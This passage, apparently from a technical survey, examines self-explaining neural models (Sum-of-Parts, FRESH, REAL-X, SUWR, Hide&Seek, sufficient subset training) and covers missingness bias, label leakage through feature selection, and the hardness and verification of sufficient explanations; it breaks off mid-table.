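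You et al. also tested SOP with fewer groups on ImageNet-S. The gains levelled off at 5 groups, and using only 2 raised the error by 6 percentage points. If the error with 5 groups was about the same as with 20, SOP's error with 2 groups was about 33%, worse than SHAP-F with a single group. SOP's advantage on photographs therefore seems to come more from combining several groups than from finding better ones.

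FRESH was at a disadvantage for a different reason. Weiqiu You and colleagues skipped the step of training a new classifier on the selected features and passed them straight to the unchanged backbone, which had been trained only on complete inputs. They wanted to compare methods that leave the backbone unchanged, but the resulting errors of 0.537 and 0.386 are a poor measure of FRESH as its designers intended it. The missing step may also explain why FRESH lost more accuracy on MultiRC here than in its original experiments.

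Some of the gap between 0.501 and 0.267 in the comparison with BagNet may come from SOP's better backbone rather than its better groups. BagNet has its own convolutional architecture, while SOP uses a vision transformer that was trained on a much larger set of images before ImageNet.

### Group size and cost

SOP learns to choose groups of a fixed size, but users may prefer smaller ones. You et al. therefore changed the share of features in each group after training. As the groups shrank below 20% on ImageNet-S, SOP's error rose more slowly than that of the other methods. On MultiRC, FRESH was slightly better at group sizes that SOP had not been trained on.

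SOP runs the backbone once for each group, so a prediction takes 20 forward passes with 20 groups and 5 with 5 groups, compared with one for BagNet or FRESH. These counts exclude the group generator, which runs most of another copy of the backbone. Training SOP takes much less compute than training a new classifier. On ImageNet, it converged after half a pass through the data.

The number of useful groups may partly reflect how SOP creates them. You et al. found that rows from the same attention head, one of several attention units that can run in parallel, produce similar groups. They used four heads for CosmoGrid but only one for photographs and text, where many of the 20 groups may therefore have been near-duplicates.

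### Overlap with objects

To test whether the groups make sense to people, You and colleagues compared them with the object outlines in ImageNet-S. They measured the overlap with intersection over union (IoU), the area that the group and the object share divided by the total area they cover together. SOP scored 0.630. The next best method, a conversion of the gradient method FullGrad, scored 0.511, and FRESH scored 0.464.

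A group of fixed size can't match every object. If a dog fills 40% of the picture, a group that covers 20% and lies entirely on the dog has an IoU of only 0.5. The blur across neighbouring patches may also have helped SOP, since most objects are connected regions. On MultiRC, You and colleagues compared the groups with passages that people had marked as relevant. SOP scored only 0.176, the same as FRESH and just below LIME-F.

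These results measure plausibility, not faithfulness, though it is reassuring that SOP tends to base its predictions on objects.

### Looking for mistakes

You et al. measured how much of SOP's groups consisted of the labelled object. The share was 64.9% when the prediction was correct and 57.3% when it was wrong, and the other self-attributing models showed a similar difference. You et al. suggest that relying on objects rather than misleading backgrounds helps a model predict correctly.

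Object size may be a simpler explanation for the gap. Small objects are often harder to recognise, and they leave more room for background in a group of fixed size. If a bird fills 5% of the picture, a group that covers 20% can be at most a quarter bird, even if it is perfectly placed. Separating the two explanations would require comparing pictures with objects of similar size. The gap is also less than 8 percentage points, which is too small for a user to tell whether any particular prediction is wrong.

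### Voids and clusters

SOP has been applied in cosmology. Matter bends the light of distant galaxies and distorts their apparent shapes, and cosmologists use these distortions to map the matter. They want to infer two numbers from these maps, $\Omega_m$, which is matter's share of the total energy in the universe, and $\sigma_8$, which describes how unevenly the matter is spread. Neural networks can learn to estimate both from simulated maps, for which the true values are known, but it is unclear which structures in the maps the networks use.

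You et al., whose team includes cosmologists, looked for voids and clusters in SOP's groups. Voids are large regions with less matter than average, and clusters are small regions with a lot of matter. The table gives the average weight of each kind of group.

| | Weight for $\Omega_m$ | Weight for $\sigma_8$ |
|---|---|---|
| Voids | 50.7% | 41.5% |
| Clusters | 34.0% | 28.5% |

Both structures mattered more for $\Omega_m$ than for $\sigma_8$, and voids mattered more than clusters. Many voids had a weight of 100%, while most clusters shared the weight with other groups. An earlier study of neural networks on low-noise maps also found that voids were the most important structure.

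The weights describe how SOP combined its predictions, but they are hard to interpret as facts about the universe for several reasons. Voids cover far more of the sky than clusters, and You and colleagues ask whether we should be surprised that voids do better. The many weights of 100% depend partly on sparsemax, which gives a group all the weight once its score is far enough above the others. SOP's error was also almost three times that of the original network, which may use the maps differently.

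The labels are also loose. You et al. count a group as a cluster if more than 1.5% of its pixels are at least 3 standard deviations above the average. A group has about 870 pixels, so 14 such pixels are enough, and the weight of a "cluster" could come largely from the other 98% of the group. The criterion for voids is stricter, since more than 60% of the pixels must be below average and so must the group's total. With both criteria, 64.7% of SOP's groups matched a structure on the paper's measure of purity, compared with 52.9% for the next best method.

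### A test with people

Weiqiu You and colleagues also tested whether people can tell which class SOP predicted from its groups. Workers on a crowdsourcing site saw a picture and four copies of it, each marked with the explanation for a different class, and chose the class that seemed correct. The test used 100 pictures from 100 classes, with three workers for each picture.

Accuracy with SOP's explanations was among the highest, but most methods scored similarly and the uncertainty was too large to tell which was best. You et al. conclude that SOP's groups differ enough between classes to be meaningful. The experiment supports little more than that, because a worker could do well by choosing the copy whose marked region best covers the main object, whether or not that region explains the model's prediction.

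### Masked inputs that the backbone never saw

SOP's backbone was trained on complete images, but within SOP it always receives images with 80% of their patches set to zero. Its logit for the dog's head may therefore depend on the black area around the head as well as the head itself. The sum would still be exact, and the atom would still not depend on what the hidden patches contain, but a user could be mistaken in reading the atom as the backbone's evidence from the visible patches alone.

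Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, show how serious this can be. They blacked out patches of ImageNet pictures and gave them to a ResNet-50. Its predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton", which resemble the pattern of black squares. When a quarter of the picture was missing, most of the new predictions had nothing to do with the original object. The researchers call this missingness bias.

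You and colleagues acknowledge the risk but argue that modern transformers are not much affected, and cite this study in support. The support is weaker than it sounds, because the vision transformer never received any black patches in the study's main experiments. A transformer processes a picture as a set of patches, so Jain, Salman and colleagues could leave some out, and the model kept most of its original predictions. SOP instead sets the patches to zero and passes all 196 to the backbone.

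More recent evidence suggests that black patches do affect transformers. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, fine-tuned a vision transformer on medical images. (Wong is also an author of SOP and of the 2022 study.) When they blacked out irrelevant parts of a brain scan, the prediction changed from "tumor" to "healthy", although the tumor was still visible. They measure the bias by comparing how often the model predicts each class with and without masking:

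$$\mathrm{Bias} = \sum_k q_k \log \frac{q_k}{p_k},$$

where $p_k$ is the share of complete inputs that the model assigns to class $k$, and $q_k$ is the share of masked inputs. If a model calls half of the complete scans healthy but 80% of the masked ones, the bias is 0.8 × log(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × log(0.2/0.5) ≈ 0.19. With no shift, it is 0.

The remedy, MCal, leaves the network unchanged and corrects its logits. It replaces the logit vector $z$ with $Wz + b$, where $W$ and $b$ are fitted so that the corrected prediction for a masked input matches the original prediction for the complete input. This consistently reduced the bias on images, text and tables, and worked best with a separate correction for each share of missing features.

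Sridhar and colleagues did not test SOP, but their correction would fit it well. Every group hides the same share of the picture, 80%, so SOP would need only one correction. Each corrected atom would still depend only on its own group, and the contributions would still add up to the output. But with 1,000 classes, $W$ and $b$ contain about a million numbers, so the correction could easily overfit. Sridhar and colleagues suggest restricting $W$ to its diagonal in such cases.

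The problem may be milder for the other two backbones. You et al. argue that blank regions are less unusual in maps of matter than in photographs. But a zero in these maps represents average density rather than missing data. If SOP selects a void, the backbone receives a low-density region surrounded by space of exactly average density, which no simulation would produce.

None of this shows how much of SOP's extra error comes from missing information and how much from unfamiliar inputs. Training the backbone on masked pictures as well could separate the two. Jain, Salman and colleagues trained a ResNet with half of the patches hidden, and its predictions became much more stable. Such training would also bring SOP closer to the validity condition of Madsen and colleagues, which requires that training cover the altered inputs. But developers could no longer use an existing backbone unchanged,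 and a backbone trained on masked pictures could also learn to infer the answer from the shape of the mask.

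## When the choice of features gives away the answer

In a rationale model, the predictor receives only the features that the selector keeps, but it can learn from which features were kept as well as from their values. Leakage occurs when the choice of features conveys information about the answer that their values do not.

Zheng, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models*, argue that leakage can make a rationale worthless as an explanation. Their argument has four premises:

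1. The selector reads the whole input.
2. It is a neural network, and flexible enough to work out the label by itself.
3. It can signal the label through which features it keeps.
4. The predictor learns from these selections, so it can learn what the signal means.

If all four hold, the selector may do the classifying and the predictor may only decode the result.

### A code of one or two words

Suppose a classifier reads a full film review and classifies it as positive or negative. A selector then keeps the first word if the classification is positive and the first two words if it is negative. The predictor soon learns to predict "positive" when it receives only one word. From "The plot is thin but the acting is very good", it receives "The" and correctly predicts a positive review. This model is as accurate as the original classifier, and its predictor receives only the rationale, but "The"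 does not explain why the review was classified as positive.

This code would be easy to notice, so Zheng and colleagues also describe a disguised version. The selector keeps the three most positive words if the classifier's answer is positive and the three most negative words if it is negative. These rationales would look sensible, although the model made its decision before it chose the words. Developers could also train a single network to imitate both the classifier and the selector, which would leave no separate classifier to find.

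Requiring comprehensive rationales doesn't solve the problem, because the selector can keep every relevant word and still add the signal at the start, and the predictor can use only that signal. Zheng and colleagues compare a rationale to the internal vector that an ordinary network passes to its last layer. The last layer uses only that vector, but people rarely treat it as an explanation because they don't understand how the network produced it. They conclude that a rationale model is interpretable only if people understand its selector.

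To see how well people understand real selectors, they trained the models of Lei and colleagues and of Bastings and colleagues on short film reviews. They then replaced single words with synonyms, such as "story" with "narrative", and kept the cases where the prediction stayed the same. The rationale still changed in 23% of these cases for the first model and 34% for the second. In the second model, more than 70% of the changes affected words other than the one replaced. Graduate students who knew machine learning tried to match rationales to the original and altered sentences. They got 45 of 80 right, close to guessing.

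These results show that the selectors are hard to predict, but they aren't evidence of a code. A selector could also be unstable because several words support the label about equally well.

### Why joint training rewards a code

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, show that developers don't need to build a code on purpose, because the usual training objective favours one. They study two methods that train a selector and predictor together. L2X keeps a number of features that the user sets in advance. INVASE gives each feature its own probability of being kept and penalises the number of kept features, so the number can vary between inputs. Both train the two networks to maximise, in effect,

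$$\log p(y \mid \text{masked input}) - \lambda \times (\text{number of features kept}).$$

In a 784-pixel image of a handwritten digit, a selector that recognises the digit can keep one pixel near the top left for a zero, the next pixel for a one, and so on. The predictor infers the digit from the pixel's position, which serves as a code, and ignores its brightness. If a faithful explanation needs 30 pixels for the same accuracy, its penalty is $30\lambda$ instead of $\lambda$, so training pushes the selector towards the code.

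Jethani and colleagues prove this whenever the input fully determines the label and there are at least as many features as classes. The best solution then keeps at most one feature per input. They extend the argument to uncertain labels by noting that each possible mask can stand for a different set of class probabilities, and twenty features allow more than a million masks.

Jethani and colleagues also prove that joint training can leave out a feature that matters for every input. Suppose a model predicts the risk of death for patients with chest pain, using a heart scan, a chest X-ray and the blood level of troponin, which indicates heart damage. The scan may be the best guide when the troponin level is abnormal, and the X-ray may be more useful when it is normal. A selector can read the troponin level and then pass only the scan or the X-ray to the predictor. The predictor can infer whether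 the level was abnormal from which one it receives, so the explanation never needs to include troponin. They call such a feature a control flow feature.

In their experiments with artificial data, the sign of an eleventh feature determined which of the other ten affected the label. INVASE selected this feature for only 38 to 47% of inputs and L2X for 24 to 62%, depending on the dataset. The proof implies that a perfectly trained INVASE would never select it. The two methods selected it at all partly because their training was imperfect, so better training could make the explanations worse.

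### EVAL-X and REAL-X

To detect codes, Jethani and colleagues train a separate predictor, EVAL-X, on randomly masked inputs, keeping each feature with a probability of one half. These masks are unrelated to the label, so EVAL-X has no code to learn. The researchers then give it the features that a selector chose. If accuracy drops sharply, the original predictor was probably using the mask as a signal.

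Their method, REAL-X, applies the same idea during training. Its predictor learns only from randomly masked inputs, while its selector learns to choose a few features from which that predictor can predict the label. They also tested BASE-X, which trains its selector the same way but trains its predictor on the features the selector chooses.

The table shows the results on handwritten digits. A network with the full image had an accuracy of 97.8%. For each method, Jethani and colleagues chose the setting that kept the fewest pixels while staying within 5% of that accuracy.

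| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy with EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X (one pixel) | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

L2X identified the digit from one pixel 96% of the time, which is impossible unless the choice of pixel encodes the digit. BASE-X signalled some ones and sevens by keeping a few pixels or none.

The other results are harder to interpret. A random mask keeps about 392 of the 784 pixels and almost never fewer than 300, so EVAL-X was not trained on very small selections. Some of the lost accuracy may come from this gap in training rather than from a code. REAL-X also had an advantage because its selector was trained with a predictor of the same kind as EVAL-X.

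The chest X-ray task was to distinguish enlarged hearts from normal ones. L2X, INVASE and BASE-X fell to between 51.7% and 54.0% under EVAL-X, about the same as guessing. Two radiologists ranked the four methods on 50 X-rays by whether the selected regions were enough for a diagnosis. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, followed by BASE-X at 2.29. The radiologists' rankings measure plausibility, but they agree with the EVAL-X results.

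### Cherry-picked evidence

REAL-X stops the predictor from learning a code, but its selector still receives the whole input and can predict a label first, then select evidence that supports it.

Suppose three judges vote yes or no, and the label is the majority verdict. The features are the three votes, which are independent and equally likely to be yes or no. A predictor trained on random masks learns that a single yes vote means a 75% chance of a yes verdict. If someone picks the vote without looking, the predictor is right 75% of the time. But a selector that sees all three votes can always show one from the majority, and the predictor is right every time.

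This predictor uses no code and draws the correct conclusion from the vote it sees. The explanation is still misleading, because one vote can't determine the verdict. With a penalty between about 0.29 and 0.41 per feature, this selector is the best solution to the REAL-X objective. EVAL-X would also predict every verdict correctly, so its accuracy would not reveal the problem.

Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024), in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage for Interpretable Machine Learning Predictions*, give a definition that covers both codes and cherry-picking. Let $S$ be the selected set and $x_S$ the values of its features. A selector has no label leakage if, for every selection it might make,

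$$p(y \mid x_S) = p(y \mid x_S,\ \text{the selector chose } S).$$

In other words, knowing that this selector chose the features must not change the probability of any label. The selector in the judges example leaks the label, because a yes vote from the first judge means a 75% chance of a yes verdict, but a 100% chance if we know that the selector chose to show that vote.

The choice of features can also reveal the values of the hidden features, which is called feature leakage. Oosterhuis and colleagues give the example of a label that equals $x_1 + x_2$, where both features are 0 or 1. The selector shows $x_1$ if both are 1, nothing if both are 0, and $x_2$ otherwise. Anyone who knows this rule can work out both features and the label, although the selector never shows more than one feature.

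They prove that a selector has neither kind of leakage if and only if it chooses $S$ with the same probability for any two inputs that have the same values for the features in $S$, whatever their other features and labels. The one-word code violates this condition because two reviews can both begin with "The" when only one is positive.

### Selecting without looking ahead

The condition is so strict that if a selector must show exactly one of three judges' votes, its choice can't depend on any of them. The probability of showing each vote may depend only on that vote, and the three probabilities must add up to 1 for every combination of votes. If changing the first vote raised the probability of showing it, the sum of the other two probabilities would have to fall, but they can't depend on the first vote. Oosterhuis and colleagues prove the same result for any number of features, provided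 that every combination of their values is possible.

Their method, sequential unmasking without reversion (SUWR), starts with every feature hidden. At each step, it either stops or reveals more features, based only on the values it has already revealed, and it can't hide a feature again. In the judges example, it could reveal the first two votes, stop if they agree and reveal the third if they don't. This gives the right verdict every time with an average of 2.5 votes, while the leaky selector seemed to need only one.

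Oosterhuis and colleagues prove that SUWR has no leakage, and conjecture that it covers every leak-free selector when all combinations of feature values are possible. They also tested SUWR and older methods on an artificial problem with ten binary features, for which the best accuracy possible without leakage could be estimated closely. SUWR stayed within this limit, but L2X, INVASE, REAL-X and TabNet, another network that selects its own features, exceeded it and must therefore leak. TabNet predicted the label perfectly from two features, although the label depended on all ten.

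Avoiding leakage didn't reduce accuracy on new data. On three artificial datasets similar to those of Jethani and colleagues, SUWR's AUROCs were 0.810, 0.816 and 0.896, each about 0.02 higher than that of the best of the other four methods. Oosterhuis and colleagues suggest that leaky methods overfit more because they can also memorise arbitrary codes. On small pictures of clothing, SUWR was more accurate with six patches than a method that used the same ten patches for every picture.

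However, SUWR doesn't produce the kind of explanation that people usually expect. It must choose where to look first without seeing any of the input, so it can't go straight to "very good" in a film review. Ordinary highlighting can, but it leaks by this definition, because highlighting "thin" as the most telling word suggests that the review contains no strong praise. A SUWR explanation shows what the model looked at and in what order, including any features that turned out to be irrelevant. Irrelevant features made up about 20% of its selections on one of the artificial datasets.

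### Switch features and random replacements

In *Hide&Seek*, Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026) extend the proof of Jethani and colleagues to more kinds of problem. They study switch features, which matter only through the range their value falls in. Suppose a shop sells ice cream only when the temperature is at least 25°C. A jointly trained selector can hide the temperature on every warm day, and the predictor can learn that a hidden temperature means "warm". The predictions remain correct, but the explanation omits the only feature that matters on all of those days.

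Ellinson and colleagues prove that such a code scores better on the training objective than an honest selection. Their result also covers numerical outputs, any number of classes, and branching rules in which different branches share some features. If 70% of days are warm, a code exists that hides the temperature 70% of the time. They stress that they prove only that the code exists, because training may fail to find it or find one that hides the feature even more often.

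In their experiments, the two ranges of the switch feature were equally likely, so the proof guarantees that a code exists that leaves the feature out half of the time. INVASE selected the switch feature in about 51% of cases, L2X in about 58% and REAL-X in 100%. INVASE missed almost no other relevant features. If it had always selected the switch feature, it would have found at least 99.8% of the relevant features instead of 83 to 90%.

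Their remedy, Hide&Seek, trains the selector and predictor together but replaces hidden values with random ones from the data instead of zeros, so the predictor can't easily tell which features are missing. In the ice cream example, it would receive the temperature of another day. Hide&Seek also identified the switch feature in 100% of cases in a typical run, and trained in about 5 seconds compared with 76 for REAL-X.

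Ellinson and colleagues claim that leakage is impossible if the mask contains only zeros and ones and the replacement values follow the distribution of the hidden features given the visible ones. But they treat the selected set as fixed, whereas the selector chooses it after reading the input. Suppose the selector shows the first vote that agrees with the majority of three judges, and coin flips replace the other two votes. Both conditions hold, and the altered votes have the same distribution as real ones. Yet the best predictor identifies the majority correctly 87.5% of the time, compared with 75% when the shown vote is chosen without looking at the votes.

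The practical version of Hide&Seek doesn't meet these conditions. It draws each replacement value separately, which can produce unrealistic combinations, and it mixes real and random values instead of replacing features completely. A feature with a mask value of 0.4 counts as unselected, but 40% of its real value still reaches the predictor. The experiments suggest Hide&Seek avoids the most common code, but they don't rule out other forms of leakage.

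Ellinson and colleagues list REAL-X among the methods that avoid leakage, while Oosterhuis and colleagues found that it leaks. These findings are compatible because REAL-X prevents its predictor from learning a code, which is enough to make its selector show the switch feature, but it doesn't prevent cherry-picking.

### Which designs leave room for leakage

The designs covered so far differ in who chooses the features and what the predictor learns from.

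| Design | How it chooses features | Can the predictor learn a code? |
|---|---|---|
| NAM, BagNet | Fixed in advance | No, there is no choice to read |
| Joint rationale models, L2X, INVASE | A selector that trains with the predictor | Yes, and training rewards it |
| FRESH | Scores from a separate model, then a simple rule | Yes, but training doesn't reward the selector for sending one |
| REAL-X | A selector that trains with a predictor of random masks | No, but the selector can cherry-pick |
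| SUWR | Step by step, from revealed features only | No |
| Sum-of-Parts | A group generator that trains with a frozen backbone | No, but the backbone may already react to some masks |

NAMs and BagNet avoid the problem completely, because fixed groups and fixed weights can't carry a message.

The FRESH classifier learns from text that another model selected, so it can learn any pattern in those selections. Jethani and colleagues object on these grounds to a similar test of explanations, in which researchers retrain a model on masked inputs. However, FRESH fixes the length of the rationale in advance, which rules out the code of one or two words. The classifier also receives the selected words as a new text, without their original positions. The support model finishes training before the classifier starts, so its training does not reward it for developing a code.

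Cherry-picking is more likely. If the support model classifies a mixed review as negative, it may score "thin but" above "very good", and the final classifier then receives only the criticism. This is the disguised selector that Zheng and colleagues describe, and it could arise unintentionally.

Sum-of-Parts (SOP) blocks codes differently, by keeping its backbone frozen so that the backbone can't learn that a group in the top left corner means "beagle". But the backbone may already respond to certain shapes. The ResNet-50 that classified pictures with black squares as crossword puzzles had learned that association before anyone masked its inputs. The group generator could learn to exploit such responses, because training rewards it for any mask that leads to the right answer.

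The generator can also select unrepresentative evidence, because it processes the whole picture before it proposes groups. The group selector can do the same, because it sets the weights after the backbone has processed every group. If two groups have "beagle" logits of 6 and 1, the weights can put the output anywhere between those values. A frozen backbone therefore doesn't ensure that the evidence in the chosen groups is representative of the picture.

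### Predicting the class from masks alone

You et al. tested SOP for leakage by training probe networks to predict the class of an ImageNet picture from its group masks. The probes saw which patches each method had selected but not what the patches contained. With 1,000 classes, guessing would be right 0.10% of the time. The table shows the percentage accuracy of three kinds of probe.

| Source of the masks | Convolutional probe | Linear probe | Transformer probe |
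|---|---|---|---|
| SOP | 0.10 | 2.62 | 0.07 |
| FullGrad-F | 13.40 | 2.95 | 0.16 |
| FRESH | 2.55 | 3.61 | 0.08 |
| SHAP-F | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| BagNet | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.28 |

You and colleagues emphasise the convolutional probe, which did no better than chance on SOP's masks but reached 13.40% on masks made from the highest FullGrad scores. They conclude that SOP's groups don't leak information about the label.

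The results from the other two probes contradict this conclusion. The linear probe, the simplest of the three, was right 2.62% of the time on SOP's masks, about 26 times chance, so these masks contain some information about the class that the convolutional probe missed. The transformer probe found almost nothing in the FullGrad masks, although the convolutional probe had shown that the information was there. A failed probe shows only that one network, trained one way, didn't detect a pattern.

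Even a perfect probe of this kind could miss a code that combines the mask with the visible values. Suppose that $x_1$ and $x_2$ are coin flips unrelated to a yes-or-no label, and that the selector can determine the label from other features. The selector shows $x_1$ alone when $x_1$ equals the label, and shows both features when it doesn't. Each choice is equally common for both labels, so the mask alone gives no information about the label, but a predictor that also sees $x_1$ can always recover it.

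A successful probe doesn't prove that there is a code either. If a method selects the patches that cover the main object, its masks will resemble the object's outline, and a probe may recognise a bottle from its shape. But the visible patches may already identify the bottle, in which case the outline adds nothing. This probe can't measure leakage, which is what the mask reveals beyond the visible values, because it isn't given those values.

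A more direct test for SOP would apply the masks from one picture to a picture of something else. If the masks from a picture of a beagle made the backbone more likely to predict "beagle" for a photograph of a teapot, the shape of the masks would be influencing the prediction.

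## Guarantees that the selected features suffice

A FRESH classifier receives only the selected words, so they are enough for its prediction by construction. Other methods give the network the whole input and then identify a small part that is supposed to be enough for the same prediction. That part may not be enough, and what "enough" means depends on what happens to the rest of the input.

### Three kinds of sufficiency

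Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, distinguish three ways to test whether a set of features is sufficient:

- **Baseline:** the prediction stays the same when we set the other features to fixed values, such as zero.
- **Probabilistic:** the prediction stays the same with a probability of at least $1-\delta$ when we draw the other features at random.
- **Robust:** the prediction stays the same however we change the other features within a stated range.

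Suppose a lender approves anyone who has an income and also has savings or a guarantor. With 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", the rule is $x_1 \wedge (x_2 \vee x_3)$. The lender approves applicant A, who has all three, and rejects applicant B, who has savings and a guarantor but no income. The baseline is zero, the random values are fair coin flips, and we require a probability of at least 70%.

| Applicant | Feature kept | Baseline | Probabilistic | Robust |
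|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (approved) | Income | Fails | Passes (75%) | Fails |
| A (approved) | Income and savings | Passes | Passes (100%) | Passes |
| B (rejected) | Savings | Passes | Fails (50%) | Fails |
| B (rejected) | Income | Passes | Passes (100%) | Passes |

The third row shows a weakness of baselines. Savings can only help an applicant, yet they count as a sufficient reason for rejecting B because the lender also rejects an applicant with nothing. For the same reason, even the empty set would count as sufficient.

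Robust sufficiency implies the other two only if the stated range includes the baseline and the random values, as it does in this example. For images, researchers usually allow only small changes to each pixel, which makes robust sufficiency a much weaker guarantee than its name suggests.

### Why the smallest subset is hard to find

People usually want the smallest sufficient subset of features. Bassan and colleagues prove that finding it for a ReLU network is NP-complete under baseline sufficiency. A fast method that worked for every network could therefore also be used to quickly solve a large class of problems that have no known fast solution.

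Their proof starts from the problem of deciding whether any choice of zeros and ones for the $n$ variables of a logical formula $\varphi$ makes it true. We can assume that setting every variable to 1 does not. They build a network that outputs 1 if $\varphi$ is true or if all its features are 1. With an input of all ones and a baseline of zero, keeping a subset of the features amounts to choosing which variables are 1. A subset smaller than the full set is sufficient exactly when it makes $\varphi$ true, so finding the smallest sufficient subset would also reveal whether $\varphi$ can be made true.

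Checking one subset for baseline sufficiency takes a single run of the network, so the difficulty comes from the number of subsets. For the other two kinds, even checking one subset is hard. Robust sufficiency requires ruling out every allowed change, and probabilistic sufficiency requires working out how often the prediction changes. Bassan and colleagues show that the robust and probabilistic problems are $\Sigma_2^P$-complete and $\mathrm{NP}^{\mathrm{PP}}$-hard, respectively, which experts believe makes them harder still.

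They also state that, for baseline sufficiency, no fast method can guarantee a subset within a factor of $n^{1-\epsilon}$ of the smallest size, for any $\epsilon > 0$, unless every NP problem has a fast solution. Their proof of this claim has a gap. It relies on the difficulty of finding the largest clique (a set of points that are all connected to each other) in a graph. But the sufficient subset consists of the points outside the clique, and a simple method can find such a set that is at most twice as large as necessary.

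The result itself is correct, as we can show by adapting the earlier proof. We add $m$ extra features that matter only to the condition that all features are 1. If $\varphi$ can be true, some set of at most $n$ features is sufficient. Otherwise, all $n+m$ are necessary. Since $m$ can be much larger than $n$, even a rough estimate of the size of the smallest sufficient set would be enough to determine whether $\varphi$ can be true.

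These are worst-case results, so a particular network may be much easier to explain.

### Sufficient subset training

Bassan and colleagues avoid the search by training a network to output a candidate subset. Their method, sufficient subset training (SST), adds a second output that shares the network's hidden layers with the usual prediction and gives each feature a number between 0 and 1. The explanation consists of the features whose number reaches a threshold, normally 0.5.

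For the review "The plot is not good", the second output might be 0.1, 0.3, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.8, which selects "not" and "good". During training, the network runs a second time with these two words kept and the other three replaced. Depending on the kind of sufficiency the developers want, the replacement can be a fixed baseline, random values, or values from an attack that repeatedly adjusts the unselected features to make the prediction fail.

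The training loss has three parts:

$$L = L_{\text{pred}} + L_{\text{faith}} + \xi\,L_{\text{card}}.$$

The first loss is the ordinary prediction error on the full input. The second loss measures how far the second run is from repeating the first run's prediction. If the first run predicts "negative" and the second gives that class a probability of 0.9, this loss is $-\ln 0.9 \approx 0.11$. With a probability of 0.6, it would be 0.51. The third loss is the sum of the numbers in the second output, here 2.3, and minimizing it encourages small subsets. A larger $\xi$ leads to smaller subsets that are less often sufficient.

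SST is not a SANN, because its prediction comes from the full input. It is also open to leakage, since the network trains on subsets that it selected after processing the full input.

The threshold also blocks the gradient, as zero-or-one masks do in rationale models, so $L_{\text{faith}}$ doesn't directly train the network's choice of features. Bassan and colleagues don't describe a way around this. The loss can still train the network to repeat its prediction from whatever features it selects, which would make the subset sufficient without making it a good guide to what mattered in the first run.

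When $\xi$ was close to zero, the network kept about 50% of the features. Bassan and colleagues explain that its second output had hardly changed from its random starting values. Several of their other models also kept close to 50%, including one for film reviews that kept 49.7% of the words, so some of these subsets may be partly arbitrary.

### Size, sufficiency and cost

Bassan and colleagues compared SST with three post-hoc methods that search for sufficient subsets in ordinary networks: Anchors, SIS and a gradient search. They tested the methods on MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small pictures in ten classes) and ImageNet. The table shows the average share of the input kept and how often the kept part was sufficient when an attack could change each pixel outside it by up to 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1.

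| Method | MNIST: kept | MNIST: sufficient | CIFAR-10: kept | CIFAR-10: sufficient | ImageNet: kept | ImageNet: sufficient | ImageNet: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 9.0% | 97.5% | 20.9% | 86.5% | 20.3% | 88.9% | 119 s |
| SIS | 2.4% | 98.1% | 0.9% | 84.6% | 0.15% | 77.3% | 262 s |
| Gradient search | 40.4% | 97.6% | 60.7% | 92.4% | 79.0% | 90.9% | 267 s |
| SST | 1.4% | 99.3% | 13.0% | 90.4% | 0.46% | 80.9% | 0.0001 s |

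SST is much faster because it produces its explanation along with the prediction. MNIST was the only dataset on which it was best on both other measures. The methods also explain different networks, so a smaller subset from SST doesn't mean it found a better explanation of the same model.

The very small subsets are less impressive than they look because the other pixels can change only slightly. An SST explanation on MNIST contains about 11 of 784 pixels, but most of the digit remains visible. When Bassan and colleagues set the other pixels to zero, subsets of this kind preserved the prediction for only 11.8% of images, close to chance for ten digits. A network trained with this zero baseline selected 23.7% of the pixels, which preserved the prediction for 96.5% of images.

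On CIFAR-10, a network trained with replacement values drawn from the full range of possible pixel values kept about half of each picture, which was sufficient only 16% of the time. With random changes of at most 0.12, it kept 9.4%, which was sufficient 88% of the time.

The text experiments used IMDB film reviews and SNLI, a set of sentence pairs in which the second sentence may follow from the first, contradict it or do neither. The baseline replaced words with BERT's mask token. SST's subsets were sufficient for 98.1% of reviews, using 29% of the words, and for 95.9% of sentence pairs, using 39%. SIS's subsets were sufficient for 97.9% of reviews, using only 23% of the words, but for just 49.3% of sentence pairs.

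The results again depended on the test. When the model was trained with the mask token replacing unselected words, its SNLI subsets were sufficient only 44.8% of the time if random words replaced them instead. Training with random words produced subsets that passed both tests more than 93% of the time, but these subsets contained 54% of the words.

SST lowered accuracy by less than 1% on both text tasks, by 2% on CIFAR-10 and by 4.7% on ImageNet. On MNIST, accuracy rose slightly with the attack and fell by 1.3% with the zero baseline. The second run roughly doubles the computation in each training step, and the attack adds much more. Training on ImageNet took about 80 hours instead of 21, even though SST made half as many passes through the data.

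### Proving sufficiency for a given input

SST encourages sufficiency on average but doesn't guarantee it for any particular input. A user can check baseline sufficiency by running the network once more. The figures for robust sufficiency are less certain, because Bassan and colleagues counted a subset as sufficient whenever their attack failed, and a stronger attack might have succeeded. The 77.3% for SIS on ImageNet is surprisingly high for an ordinary network when 99.85% of the pixels could be attacked, so this attack may have been weak.

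A neural network verifier can prove that a subset of features is sufficient. A ReLU network is linear once we fix which of its ReLUs are active, so a verifier can, in principle, check each pattern of active ReLUs with ordinary linear methods. If no allowed change to the other features alters the prediction in any pattern, the subset is sufficient. The number of patterns grows exponentially with the size of the network, so researchers have mostly applied such proofs to small networks.

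*Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) describes how to find a minimal subset through repeated checks. We start with all features fixed and try to free them one at a time, keeping a feature free only if the verifier proves that the prediction can't change. The resulting subset is minimal in the sense that we can't free any other feature. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) distinguishes such a subset from the smallest possible one.

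We can see the difference in the lender's Neural Additive Model from earlier, which gave an applicant a logit of 0.5. Suppose the features can vary within a stated range, and we know the lowest value each term can take.

| Feature | Contribution | Lowest possible contribution | Largest drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| Missed payments | −1.1 | −1.2 | 0.1 |
| Years at current address | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.3 |

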